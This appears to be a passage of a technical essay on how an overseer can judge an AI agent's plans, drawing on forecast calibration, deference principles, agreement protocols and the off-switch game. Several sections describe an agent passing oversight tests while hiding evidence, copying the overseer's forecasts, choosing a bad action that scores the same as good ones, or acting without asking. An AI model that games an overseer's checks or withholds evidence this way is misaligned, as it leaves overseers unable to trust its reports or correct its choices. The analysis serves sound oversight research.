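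### Refinement and Blackwell's ordering

Two forecasters can both be calibrated and differ greatly in usefulness. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score is the variance of the weather among days with the same forecast, averaged over all days. Lower is better for both.

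| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second forecaster sorts the days perfectly but gives them the wrong probabilities, while the third gives the right probability but sorts the days in a useless way. Since anyone can achieve a calibration score near zero, Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the whole Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to other scoring rules and to events with more than two possible outcomes.

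DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, define one calibrated forecaster as at least as refined as another if adding noise to the first's forecasts could produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as the second's. They prove that this is equivalent to the first forecaster being better in Blackwell's sense. This comparison depends only on how often each forecaster uses each forecast, so an overseer could make it without matching the two records case by case.

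The central condition requires pairing forecaster A's forecasts with forecaster B's forecasts of the same events. According to DeGroot and Fienberg, A's forecast alone is as good as having both exactly when, for every pair of forecasts that occurs, the frequency of rain given both equals the frequency given A's alone. For a calibrated overseer, this condition is redundancy for the payoff, with each party's forecast in place of its evidence. It implies that A is at least as refined as B, but the converse is false.

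*A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) gives an example of how badly a calibrated expert can fail when tested against another's forecasts. Two experts each forecast 1/4 in a quarter of cases and 3/4 in the rest, independently of each other. The event happens exactly when their forecasts agree. Each expert is calibrated, because when the first says 1/4, the second agrees a quarter of the time, and when the first says 3/4, the second agrees three quarters of the time. They are equally refined, and neither is very informative alone. But anyone who hears both forecasts knows the outcome for certain, and when both experts say 1/4, the event always happens.

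We can also use the split into calibration and refinement to measure the failure. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that the two scores still sum to the Brier score if we sort cases more finely than by the overseer's own forecast. For the sources with independent errors, the overseer's Brier score is 0.090, all of it refinement when we sort by the overseer's forecast alone. If we sort by both forecasts, the refinement score falls to 0.084 and the calibration score rises from zero to 0.006. In a long record, this calibration score estimates only a lower bound on the earlier measure of failure, because the agent's forecast may leave out much of the agent's evidence.

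A calibration score near zero is reassuring even for decisions whose losses aren't measured by squared error. Any decision problem defines a scoring rule, in which the loss is what a person loses by taking the action that looks best given the forecast. Foster and Hart show that the calibration score under this rule equals the person's regret, which is how much better they would have done by taking the action that was best in hindsight for each forecast. They also show that, if payoffs are bounded, this regret is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary calibration score. The same bound holds when we sort cases by both forecasts. So if the overseer's score is near zero after that sorting, knowing the agent's forecasts would have improved few decisions by much. However, the constant grows with the stakes, and a score of 0.006 was enough to make the agent's reading valuable for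 the risky action.

### Forecasts of quantities and encompassing regressions

Most payoffs can take more than two values. Strähl and Ziegel's *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2017) extends the test to forecasters who announce a whole probability distribution for a number, such as next year's inflation. Each forecaster in their model has private information as well as the public history, which brings the model closer to oversight than Feinberg and Stewart's. A forecaster is ideal if their distribution is correct given their own information, and cross-ideal if it is also correct given everybody's information combined, which means that the other forecasters' evidence is redundant.

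In one example, the outcome is normally distributed around zero with a variance that changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the variance, and the other knows only the distribution it is drawn from. Both forecasters are ideal, so an overseer who checked the second alone would find nothing wrong, but only the first is cross-ideal.

Strähl and Ziegel test such forecasts by checking where each outcome fell within the announced distribution. If the forecasts are right, outcomes should land in the bottom tenth of the distribution a tenth of the time, in the next tenth equally often, and so on. For a cross-calibrated forecaster, this pattern must hold whatever the other forecasters announced. Some of their diagnostic plots show which part of the distribution is wrong, which would help an overseer who cares mostly about the worst outcomes. They apply the methods to the Bank of England's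 inflation forecasts.

Another example shows why it matters how the cases are grouped. A forecaster knows the correct distribution but announces an even mixture of it and a copy shifted by 1, up or down according to a coin toss. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors from the two shifts balance, so the forecaster is cross-calibrated with respect to three rivals and still isn't ideal. The error shows up only if the test also takes the forecaster's own announcement into account. An overseer who groups cases by the agent's forecast alone is in effect asking whether the agent could predict the error before scoring, and one who groups them by both forecasts is asking whether the agent could do so after scoring.

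Economists often use a regression in place of groups. They fit the equation

outcome = constant + b × (overseer's score) + c × (agent's forecast) + error

to the record. If the overseer's score has a weight of 1 and the agent's forecast a weight of 0, the overseer's score is said to encompass the agent's. With the flipped copy, the weights are exactly 1 and 0. With independent errors, they are about 0.94 and 0.40, so the agent's forecast clearly adds something.

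A regression estimates only three numbers from the whole record, so it needs far fewer cases than a test with dozens of groups, and it works for payoffs of any size. But it assumes that the two forecasts combine linearly. In DeGroot's example, the regression gives both experts a weight of 1, which correctly shows that each forecast adds information to the other. Yet when both experts say 1/4, it predicts a probability of −0.125 for an event that always happens. A weight of zero is therefore weaker evidence that a forecast is redundant than matching frequencies in every group. Regression is a sensible first check, and grouping the cases can then reveal any pattern it misses.

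### Which of two forecasters is better

Some tests ask only which forecaster to trust. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, compare how probable each forecaster made the actual record. Multiply together the probabilities that the first forecaster gave to what happened in each period, and call the product F. Do the same for the second to get G. The confidence in the first forecaster is then

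F / (F + G).

Suppose a fair coin lands heads five times in ten tosses. One forecaster said 60% heads each time and the other said 10%. The first forecaster's probabilities make this record about 135 times as likely as the second's do, so the confidence in the first is 0.993. This high confidence shows that the first forecaster is closer to the truth than the second, although both are wrong.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky derive this test from three requirements, and no essentially different test meets all three. The test shouldn't depend on the forecasters' names. Neither forecaster should expect it to favour the other strongly. A forecaster who gives an event much more probability than the other does should see some chance that the test will favour them.

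The test is certain to identify a correct forecaster if the two forecasters' probability distributions over infinite sequences are mutually singular, meaning that one gives probability 1 to some set of sequences to which the other gives probability 0. This is true of two forecasters who always disagree by a fixed amount, as with the coin. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that no test can guarantee the right answer for pairs that aren't mutually singular, such as the overseer and agent with different Beta priors. If the long-run success rate is 0.6, confidence in the overseer settles near 0.69 as the record grows. This uncertainty does little harm in the long run, because the two parties' forecasts merge.

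Ranking the forecasters does not test the central condition. With the 90% and 70% sources, the overseer's forecasts typically make the record about 300 times as probable as the agent's do after only 20 cases, whether the agent has a flipped copy or independent errors. The test would quickly and correctly identify the overseer as the better forecaster in both cases, but it would not show that the agent's forecasts are worth listening to when its errors are independent.

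### Correcting forecasts without knowing the subject

An overseer who fails the split test can use the same record to improve. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* gives a simple way to correct another person's forecasts, by replacing each one with the frequency of the event in all earlier periods when that person made the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days for which a forecaster said 70%, their next 70% forecast becomes 40%. The corrected forecasts have a Brier score at most slightly above the original forecaster's refinement score. The correction therefore removes nearly all of the calibration error and keeps the expertise the forecaster used to sort the days.

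The method requires no knowledge of the weather, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the original forecasts. It uses the forecasts only to sort days into groups, so labels such as "red day" and "blue day" would work as well as numbers.

With several forecasters, the method's forecast is the event's frequency in earlier periods when they made the same combination of forecasts. In the long run, its score is about as good as the refinement score from sorting periods by those combinations, or better. So an overseer whose source has errors independent of the agent's would learn to announce about 0.955 when the forecasts were 0.9 and 0.7, and about 0.794 when they were 0.9 and 0.3, without finding out what the agent had seen.

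The cost of learning is at most

(number of combinations) × (ln t + 1) / t

after t periods. With four combinations, this is about 0.032 after 1,000 cases, much more than the gain of 0.006 from using the agent's forecasts. The bound falls below the gain only after about 6,800 cases. It allows for an adversary, though. If the cases are independent and the overseer starts each combination at 0.5, the expected cost after 1,000 cases is closer to 0.003, and the correction already pays for itself.

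The improvement may also depend on what the overseer uses the forecasts for. Calibration carries over from squared error to every bounded scoring rule, but Foster and Hart give an example in *Proper Calibeating* where calibeating does not. Corrected forecasts can match the original's refinement under squared error but fall short of it under another rule. This happens because the most useful way to sort the cases depends on the decision, which is also why the 90% source was better for an even bet and the one-sided source was better for the risky action.

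The simple averaging method works for every scoring rule whose losses change gradually with the forecast, but Foster and Hart show that it doesn't work for all bounded rules. If someone acts only when the forecast is above a cut-off, such as 0.85 for the risky action, the loss jumps at the cut-off and the guarantee doesn't apply. A more elaborate method covers these cases too. It randomises, and it sorts past cases by its own forecast as well as by the original one. An overseer who approves or refuses plans uses cut-offs, and would need this method to get the full guarantee.

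### What the record has to contain

All of these methods compare forecasts with outcomes, so they can't be used when nobody measures the payoff, as with the waste monitor that logs only harmless batches. Outcomes may also be available only for plans that someone carried out. The central condition covers every action the agent could have submitted, but a record of approved plans contains no evidence about how well the overseer scored the other actions.

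Calibration also depends on when the forecaster learns the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, point out that a forecaster who doesn't learn earlier outcomes before making later forecasts can expect to be calibrated only under further conditions. Suppose an overseer scores 500 plans at 0.9 in one afternoon, and all of them depend on whether the same supplier is honest. Either all 500 will succeed or all will fail, so the success rate will be 100% or 0%, even if 0.9 was a reasonable score for each plan. A calibration test should therefore count the 500 plans as a single case.

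The theorems about cross-calibration concern endless sequences, and an actual record may be too short to support firm conclusions. In the earlier example of sources with independent errors, the true frequency is 0.794 in the group where the overseer says 0.9 and the agent says 0.3. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 77 cases in this group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 0.9. The group contains 17% of all cases, so the overseer needs a record of about 450. If both parties forecast in steps of 10%, there are 121 possible groups, and many will be nearly empty. If the overseer tests them all, some will probably look wrong by chance. Feinberg and Stewart note that their test exposes a false expert in finite time, but that there may be no upper limit on this time that holds for every strategy. For a disaster that happens once in ten thousand cases, a record of several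 hundred will probably contain no example.

Even an endless record shows only forecasts, and an agent can have evidence that matters but doesn't affect its forecasts. In the exclusive-or case, the overseer and the agent both announce 1/2 every time and both pass, although their combined evidence would determine every outcome. An agent can also produce a clean record on purpose, by always announcing the same number or copying the overseer's last forecast. Splitting the record by the agent's forecasts then reveals nothing about what it has observed, so the overseer can pass every test in this section while the agent knows which plans are bad.

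## What the overseer can do with the agent's stated estimate

An agent that copies the overseer's forecasts reveals nothing about what it knows, so suppose instead that the agent honestly reports what it thinks each action is worth. It may still be unable to share its evidence, perhaps because the overseer couldn't understand it. The overseer can let the agent decide, or make the decision itself after hearing the estimate.

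These can lead to different results in the Parkinson's example. After testing the waste, an agent estimates the laboratories at 10 if the waste is harmless and 2 if it is toxic. It estimates the computers at 3 either way. If it decides by these estimates, it chooses the laboratories when the waste is harmless and the computers when it is toxic. The table gives the average payoff at each site.

| Site | Overseer decides alone | Agent decides | Overseer hears the estimate, then decides |
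|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Open | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

At the sealed site, letting the agent decide is worse than ignoring it. The agent doesn't know that the site is sealed, so it gives up laboratories worth 6 for computers worth 3 when the waste is toxic. At either site, an overseer who hears the agent's estimate of "2" does at least as well as anyone else, because they can infer that the waste is toxic and combine this with what they know about the site.

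That inference requires the overseer to know how the agent's estimates depend on its evidence. An overseer who knows only that the agent is good at estimating needs a simpler rule. Philosophers have proposed several such rules for deferring to experts.

### Adopting the agent's estimate

The simplest rule is to believe whatever the expert believes. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of a local weather forecaster: if her probability for rain is 60%, the listener's becomes 60% too. Philosophers call this principle Reflection. For payoffs, it requires that

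E_overseer[f(a) | the agent's estimate is x] = x.

If the agent's evidence refines the overseer's, Reflection follows from the rule of iterated expectations. An overseer who has not yet visited the site can therefore adopt the agent's estimate of 2. After visiting, they can infer from the same estimate that the laboratories are worth 6 or −2, depending on what they saw.

Reflection also fails when the expert is unsure of its own expertise. Suppose everyone knows that an agent's evidence supports a 90% probability that a plan is good if the plan is in fact good, and 20% if it is bad. If the agent were certain that its evidence supported 90%, it could infer that the plan was good. But it doubts its own reasoning, so it stays at 90%. An overseer who learns that the evidence supports 90% has no such doubts and becomes certain that the plan is good. Reflection would require the overseer to be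 at 90% too, which would violate the laws of probability.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such an expert modest. It shows that nobody can satisfy Reflection while thinking that the expert might be modest, because learning a modest expert's opinion always gives the listener a fact the expert was unsure of. Requiring Reflection would therefore rule out deferring to most real experts, who are seldom certain that they have read their evidence correctly.

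A common repair is New Reflection, the rule of adopting the opinion that the expert would have after learning that its own opinion was the expert one. In the example, both the agent and the overseer would become certain that the plan is good on learning this, so their opinions match.

But New Reflection is too easy to satisfy. Suppose instead that the agent gives the plan a 20% chance of being good when it is good and an 80% chance when it is bad, and that the overseer initially thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If the agent learned that 20% was the expert opinion, it would infer that the plan was good, and so would the overseer. New Reflection therefore holds, even though the overseer knows that the agent's estimate always favors the wrong answer. If the agent had to bet 1 point at even odds on whether the plan was good, it would always lose.

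This agent's reports are still extremely useful, because an overseer who hears "20%" and bets that the plan is good wins every time. An estimate can therefore be useful to the overseer even when it would be a mistake to let the agent act on it.

### Letting the agent decide

Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between the other two, called Total Trust. It requires that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

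E_overseer[X | the agent's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

If the overseer learns that the agent's estimate of X is at or above some threshold, the overseer's own estimate must be too. Applying the same rule to −X means that if the agent's estimate is at or below a threshold, the overseer's must be too. For the laboratories' payoff, an overseer at the open site meets both requirements without satisfying Reflection. They estimate 10 when the agent's estimate is 10, and −2 when it is 2. An overseer at the sealed site estimates 6 when the agent's estimate is 2, which fails the second requirement because 6 is above 2.

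When the number of possible worlds is finite, Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to each of two other conditions:

- For any decision whatever, the overseer expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide, using the overseer's aims, as by picking an action themselves without hearing from the agent.
- The overseer expects the agent's estimate of any quantity to be at least as accurate as their own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable in this sense if anyone who wants a good score should state their true estimate.

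Part of the proof goes as follows. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that for some X and t the overseer expects X to average less than t when the agent's estimate is at least t. Now suppose the agent can choose between X and a sure payment slightly below t. The agent takes X exactly when its estimate is at least t, and in those cases the overseer expects X to be worth less than the payment. So the overseer would rather take the payment every time than let the agent choose.

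The phrase "every reasonable measure" matters because evidence that an agent makes smaller squared errors is not enough to justify handing over decisions with large downsides. Suppose an agent gives half of all plans a 90% chance of being good, and 80% of those plans are good. It gives the other half a 40% chance, and none of those are good. An overseer who knows only that 40% of all plans are good has an expected squared error of 0.24, while the agent's is 0.165. Yet the overseer shouldn't let the agent decide on the earlier risky action, which is worth 3 if the plan is good and −17 if it is bad. The agent would accept the action whenever it gave a plan a 90% chance, for an average payoff of −0.50 over all cases, while refusing is worth 0.

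Total Trust also covers all kinds of quantities, and checking only yes-or-no questions can miss a problem. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* discusses an example from Haim Gaifman with three worlds that the overseer considers equally likely. In world 1 the agent splits its probability equally between worlds 1 and 2, in world 2 between 2 and 3, and in world 3 between 3 and 1. The overseer can adopt the agent's probability for any single yes-or-no question about which world is actual.

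Now suppose an action is worth 0, 2 and −1 in the three worlds, and a safe alternative is worth 0.75. The agent estimates the action's worth at 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so it takes the action only in world 1, where the true value is 0. Letting the agent decide yields 0.5 on average, less than the safe alternative.

Gallow proves that cycles like this one are the only cases where exact agreement holds on each question separately but not on the agent's whole set of probabilities. An overseer is unlikely to meet such a cycle, because even distinguishing whether an irrelevant coin landed heads or tails breaks the pattern. But Dorst and colleagues found that the weaker requirement, "if the agent's probability is at least t, so is mine", can hold for every yes-or-no question in less peculiar cases where Total Trust fails. In their example, the agent would accept a particular bet whatever it had seen, and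 the overseer expects that bet to lose money.

The overseer can check whether an agent deserves Total Trust by looking at the opinions the agent might hold. Each must be a weighted average of what the agent would think if it learned that this was the expert opinion and the other opinions it thinks might be the expert one. The overseer's own opinion must also be an average of the agent's possible opinions. The agent that says 90% or 20% passes. If it learned that 90% was the expert opinion, it would move to 100%, and 90% lies between 100% and 20%. If it learned that 20% was the expert opinion, it would move to 0%, and 20% lies between 0% and 90%. The overseer's 50% also lies between the two possible reports. The agent that leans the wrong way fails, because 20% does not lie between 100% and 80%.

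*Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026) shows that these equivalences can fail when there are infinitely many worlds. In one example, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the agent learns only that the number of tosses is at least n, where n is the true number. The overseer totally trusts this agent, but the agent may always choose a bet that pays nothing from a certain infinite list. This example requires payoffs that grow without limit. In another, payoffs are bounded and the overseer should let the agent decide, but Total Trust fails because of a single outcome with probability zero. Neither example seems a serious worry for an overseer choosing among ordinary plans.

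### Having something to add

Most experts deserve trust only on some subjects. *Local Trust*, an online essay based on work by Dorst and colleagues, applies their principle to a single subject. Its example is a weather forecaster with the following record.

| Forecast of rain | How often she makes it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 of days | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 of days | 70% |
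| 25% | 2/5 of days | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 of days | 0% |

It rains on 40% of all days. When the forecaster gives at least a 75% chance of rain, it rains 75% of the time, so a listener can trust her about rain. But a listener who hears exactly 75% should believe the chance is 70%, even if the forecaster has no doubts about her own expertise.

Suppose a bet wins 7 points if it rains and loses 18 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the chance of rain is at least 72%. A listener who decides without a forecast refuses the bet and gets 0. The forecaster would take it when she says 75% or 100%, and would average 0.30 points per day. A listener who hears her forecast and corrects it takes the bet only when she says 100%, and averages 0.47. The listener is therefore right to hand over the decision if the only alternative is to decide without her forecast, but would do better to hear the forecast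 and correct it.

The forecaster and the listener who has corrected her forecast choose differently only on rain bets with a cut-off between 70% and 75%. If hearing and correcting each estimate takes much of an overseer's time, it may be sensible to leave most decisions to a trusted agent and check only the close ones.

An overseer usually needs this limited kind of trust, because they want to rely on the agent about the payoffs of a few plans. The overseer totally trusts the agent's estimate of a single quantity exactly when they expect that estimate to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure. For decisions, Dorst and colleagues proved only one direction of the corresponding result, that an overseer who would let the agent make every decision that depends on a question totally trusts it on that question. They conjecture that the converse is also true.

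### Why splitting the difference fails

If an overseer scores a plan at 0.9 and the agent says 0.7, the combined estimate can lie outside that range. For example, if the earlier 90% and 70% sources have independent errors and both read "good", the plan is good with probability 0.955. Each party has evidence in the plan's favour that the other lacks, and settling on 0.8 would count neither piece in full.

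Weatherson discusses a more general result that Gallow proved in 2018. Suppose someone would adopt either of two experts' probabilities if they heard only that one, and thinks the two might differ. This person can't consistently plan to adopt a fixed weighted average of the two whenever they differ. Across the cases where the first expert says 0.7, the person's planned probabilities must average 0.7, so the second expert's probabilities must also average 0.7. The same holds with the experts' roles reversed. Each expert's probability must therefore equal the expected value of the other's, given the first, and this is possible only if the two are always equal.

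Snow Zhang extended the result to rules with varying weights. If each expert can give only finitely many forecasts, no rule can always give a value strictly between their forecasts when they disagree. Weatherson constructs a case with infinitely many possible forecasts where such a rule exists. In his case, an event happens if the sum of three independent, normally distributed numbers is positive. One expert knows the first number and the other knows the sum of the first two. A coin toss decided which expert is which, and the listener hasn't seen the result.

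In this case, the expert with the more extreme forecast is probably better informed. If one expert says 0.75 and the other says 0.9, the listener's estimate should be about 0.88. If the second expert says 0.6 instead, it should be about 0.70. The right weight for each forecast depends on both forecasts and on how the experts got their evidence, so an overseer can't choose the weights from the experts' general reputations.

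### Reaching agreement by turns

The overseer can also reply to the agent's estimate, and the two can continue until they agree. By Aumann's theorem, their estimates must be equal once both are common knowledge. The smallest set of worlds commonly known to contain the true one consists of whole groups from the overseer's partition. If it is common knowledge that the overseer's estimate is s, the estimate must be s in each of these groups, so the payoff averages s over the whole set. By the same argument, the agent's estimate is also the payoff's average over that set, so the two estimates are equal.

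John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that parties with a common prior and finitely many possible worlds can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates. In world 4 of the Parkinson's example, the overseer announces an estimate of 4 for the laboratories. The agent infers from this that the site is open and announces −2, which reflects both parties' evidence, so the overseer adopts it.

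The exchange can take longer, and a party can convey something new by repeating a number. A textbook example has nine equally likely worlds and a plan that works only in worlds 3 and 4. The overseer knows only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true world, and the agent knows only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. The true world is 1.

| Turn | Speaker | Chance that the plan works | What the announcement reveals |
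|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overseer | 1/3 | The world is not 7, 8 or 9 |
| 2 | Agent | 1/2 | The world is 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | Overseer | 1/3 | The world is not 4 |
| 4 | Agent | 1/3 | |

In world 4, the overseer would have been certain on the third turn that the plan works. The overseer instead repeats its estimate of 1/3, so the agent rules out world 4 and adopts that estimate.

Aaronson proved that the parties can agree to within ε on a quantity between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order 1/(δε²). This bound doesn't depend on how much they know, and the same order suffices if each message is only two bits long.

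To see why, imagine an onlooker who hears the announcements but has no other evidence. After each announcement the onlooker adopts the speaker's estimate, since the speaker knows everything the onlooker does. Each update reduces the onlooker's expected squared error by the average square of the change in the estimate. If successive announcements differ by more than ε with probability more than δ, this reduction is more than δε². The expected squared error starts at no more than 1/4, so this can happen fewer than 1/(4δε²) times. For agreement to within 0.1 in 95% of cases, the limit is 500 announcements.

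This is an upper limit on the number of turns, and many conversations are much shorter. But the argument shows only that the parties nearly agree at some point. Aaronson notes that they can do so for many turns and then disagree sharply on the next.

### When agreement pools the evidence

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the parties have used all their evidence. In the exclusive-or case, for instance, they agree from the start. An overseer therefore needs a reason to think that an agreed estimate is close to the pooled one.

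*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a sufficient condition, which is that the two parties' evidence is substitutable. This means that learning the agent's evidence reduces squared error by no more for someone who already has the overseer's evidence than for someone who doesn't. The inequality must hold however a conversation might narrow down what each party has seen. The table compares the two reductions in four earlier examples.

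| Case | Reduction for someone with no evidence | Reduction for the overseer | Substitutable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% source and flipped copy | 0.04 | 0 | Yes |
| 90% and 70% sources, independent errors | 0.04 | 0.006 | Yes |
| Laboratories in the Parkinson's example | 16 | 20 | No |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0.25 | No |

The figures for the overseer are the earlier measure of how badly the central condition fails. In the Parkinson's example, the waste test is more valuable to someone who knows the site, because toxic waste matters more at an open site. The condition fails in this example, but the conversation still pools the evidence, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

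Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the evidence is substitutable and the average squared gap between the two estimates is at most 4ε, then each estimate's average squared distance from the estimate based on the pooled evidence is at most 10ε^(1/3), whatever form the conversation takes. If substitutability fails by a small amount, the bound rises by the same amount. Once the estimates are close, they also stay fairly close, unlike in Aaronson's general case.

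The bound is weak in practice. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate, the parties' estimates would have to be within about 0.00006 of each other. Many pairs will be far closer to the pooled estimate than the bound guarantees, but an overseer can't infer from the theorem alone that a rough agreement is accurate.

Squared error is also a poor measure of agreement about disasters. Suppose one party puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other at one in ten billion. The squared difference is only 0.0001, but the two parties would probably want very different precautions. Frongillo and colleagues extend their result to a large family of other measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which these two estimates are far apart, but the evidence must then be substitutable under the chosen measure as well.

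### Agreement without perfect reasoning

All these results assume a correct common prior and perfect updating. Aaronson showed that parties with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians with an amount of computation that doesn't depend on how much they know. But that amount grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, which makes the method impractical.

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace perfect updating with a form of calibration. In one example, a doctor works with a predictive model. The model has learned from many more patients, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two take turns stating predictions until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

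The requirement is "conversation calibration", the earlier cross-calibration test applied turn by turn. At each turn, a party's predictions must be calibrated within each group of cases that share the same preceding prediction from the other party. A Bayesian with a correct prior passes this test, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that approximately passes it, whoever the other party is.

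If both parties pass, then over a long enough series of cases they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) turns in all but a fraction δ of cases. The argument is similar to the one about the onlooker. When a calibrated party changes its estimate by a large amount, its squared error falls, and squared error can't keep falling forever. Longer conversations therefore come with larger gains in accuracy.

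The parties can also exchange recommended actions instead of numbers. They stop when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best available, judged by the human's aims. This takes at most 1/(εδ) turns. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 200 turns, compared with 2,000 for numerical predictions. An overseer who finds it hard to put a number on a plan may also find recommendations easier to give.

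Calibration alone doesn't ensure that the agreed prediction pools the evidence. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, add a requirement that does, at least in part. In every group of cases, each party's predictions must be at least as accurate as the best rule, from some chosen class, that uses only that party's evidence. In the long run, the final predictions are then about as accurate as the best rule from a class of rules that use both parties' evidence.

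This works only if the classes satisfy a "weak learning" condition. Whenever some joint rule predicts better than a constant, some rule that uses only one party's evidence must also do so, even if only slightly. Weighted sums of the evidence, with limits on the size of the weights, satisfy this condition because if a weighted sum of everyone's evidence helps to predict the outcome, at least one party's part of the sum must help too.

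It follows that when perfect Bayesians with a common prior agree, their shared estimate is at least as accurate as the best such weighted sum, whatever the prior. This guarantee covers some cases where the evidence isn't substitutable, but it can be trivial. In the exclusive-or case, the best weighted sum is the constant 1/2, which the parties already announce.

Suppose the agent reads a meter that shows the payoff plus an error, and only the overseer knows the error. The payoff and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent's best estimate of the payoff is half the reading, and the overseer's is always 0. Someone who knew only these two estimates could do no better than the agent, whose average squared error is 1/2. But an overseer who hears the agent's estimate can double it to recover the reading, then subtract the error to get the exact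 payoff.

Collina and colleagues prove that such cases are a general obstacle to combining two fixed predictions. Even when the best rules are all weighted sums, the parties' initial estimates may not be enough for an accurate prediction. One party has to reconsider its own evidence in light of the other's estimate. If an overseer asks a third person to merge the overseer's score with the agent's, the result can therefore miss information that the overseer or the agent would have used in replying to the other.

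These protocols need outcomes for many similar cases, and the overseer can verify only some of their requirements. For example, an agent that repeats a calibrated overseer's predictions passes the calibration test. If the agent has evidence that would have improved the prediction, it violates the 2025 requirement, but the overseer can't detect this without access to that evidence.

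## When the agent chooses the action and what to reveal

An agent that withholds evidence may benefit from the overseer's ignorance. So far, the agent has either wanted a high score or reported its estimates honestly. Suppose instead that it has aims the overseer doesn't share.

Ten actions look the same to an overseer, who knows only that nine are worth 1 and one is worth 0. The overseer therefore scores each at 0.9. The agent knows which one is bad, but if it cares only about its score, it has no reason to avoid that action, because all ten score the same. If the agent also gets a private benefit of 0.01 from the bad action, it will pick that action every time, and the overseer will get 0 instead of the expected 0.9.

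More accurate scores don't necessarily help. If only one of a thousand actions is bad, each action scores 0.999. The measure of failure for a single action falls from 0.09 to about 0.001, but the agent still picks the bad action and the overseer still gets 0.

### When selection is harmless

Now suppose the agent doesn't know which of the ten actions is bad, but has a private reason to prefer the seventh. It submits the seventh action every time, and the overseer gets 0.9 on average, which matches the score. The agent's motives are no better than before, but its choice no longer gives any information about the payoff.

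The central condition guarantees this in general, because it keeps the score accurate for any action the agent picks, regardless of why the agent picks it. A selfish agent may still submit an action that scores 0.6 when another would have scored 0.9, if the private benefit matters more to it than the lost score. But the overseer can see the 0.6, which is an accurate estimate of what they will get, and can refuse any action that scores too low.

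Without the condition, a score averages over cases that the agent can tell apart, and the agent decides which of them the overseer will face. An overseer who knows the agent's motives can allow for this. They would score whichever of the ten actions the agent submits 0, and take a safe alternative worth 0.5 if they had one. This protects them from the bad action, but they also lose the nine good ones. Since all ten actions earn the same score, the agent still has no reason to submit a good one.

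### The off-switch game when neither side sees everything

An agent can have reason to bypass its overseer even when they have the same aims. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that shares a human's aims but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether it goes ahead. Because the human knows what they want, the robot does best to wait if the human is rational.

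That result assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the robot each get their own evidence about the state, and both receive the same payoff. In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete files from a human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it gives a payoff of 0. All four cases are equally likely.

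| Operating system (seen by the human) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approving on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This yields (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest average they can reach. So even when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares their aims, the best joint plan can have the assistant sometimes act without asking.

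This conflict does not arise when one side's evidence is redundant given the other's. Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal plan has the assistant always wait if its evidence is redundant given the human's, and that some optimal plan has it never wait if the human's evidence is redundant given the assistant's. Neither side has to know the full state, because the better-informed side makes no mistake that the other could have corrected. Since the only decision is whether to go ahead, it would be enough here too for the evidence to be redundant for the payoff.

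Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

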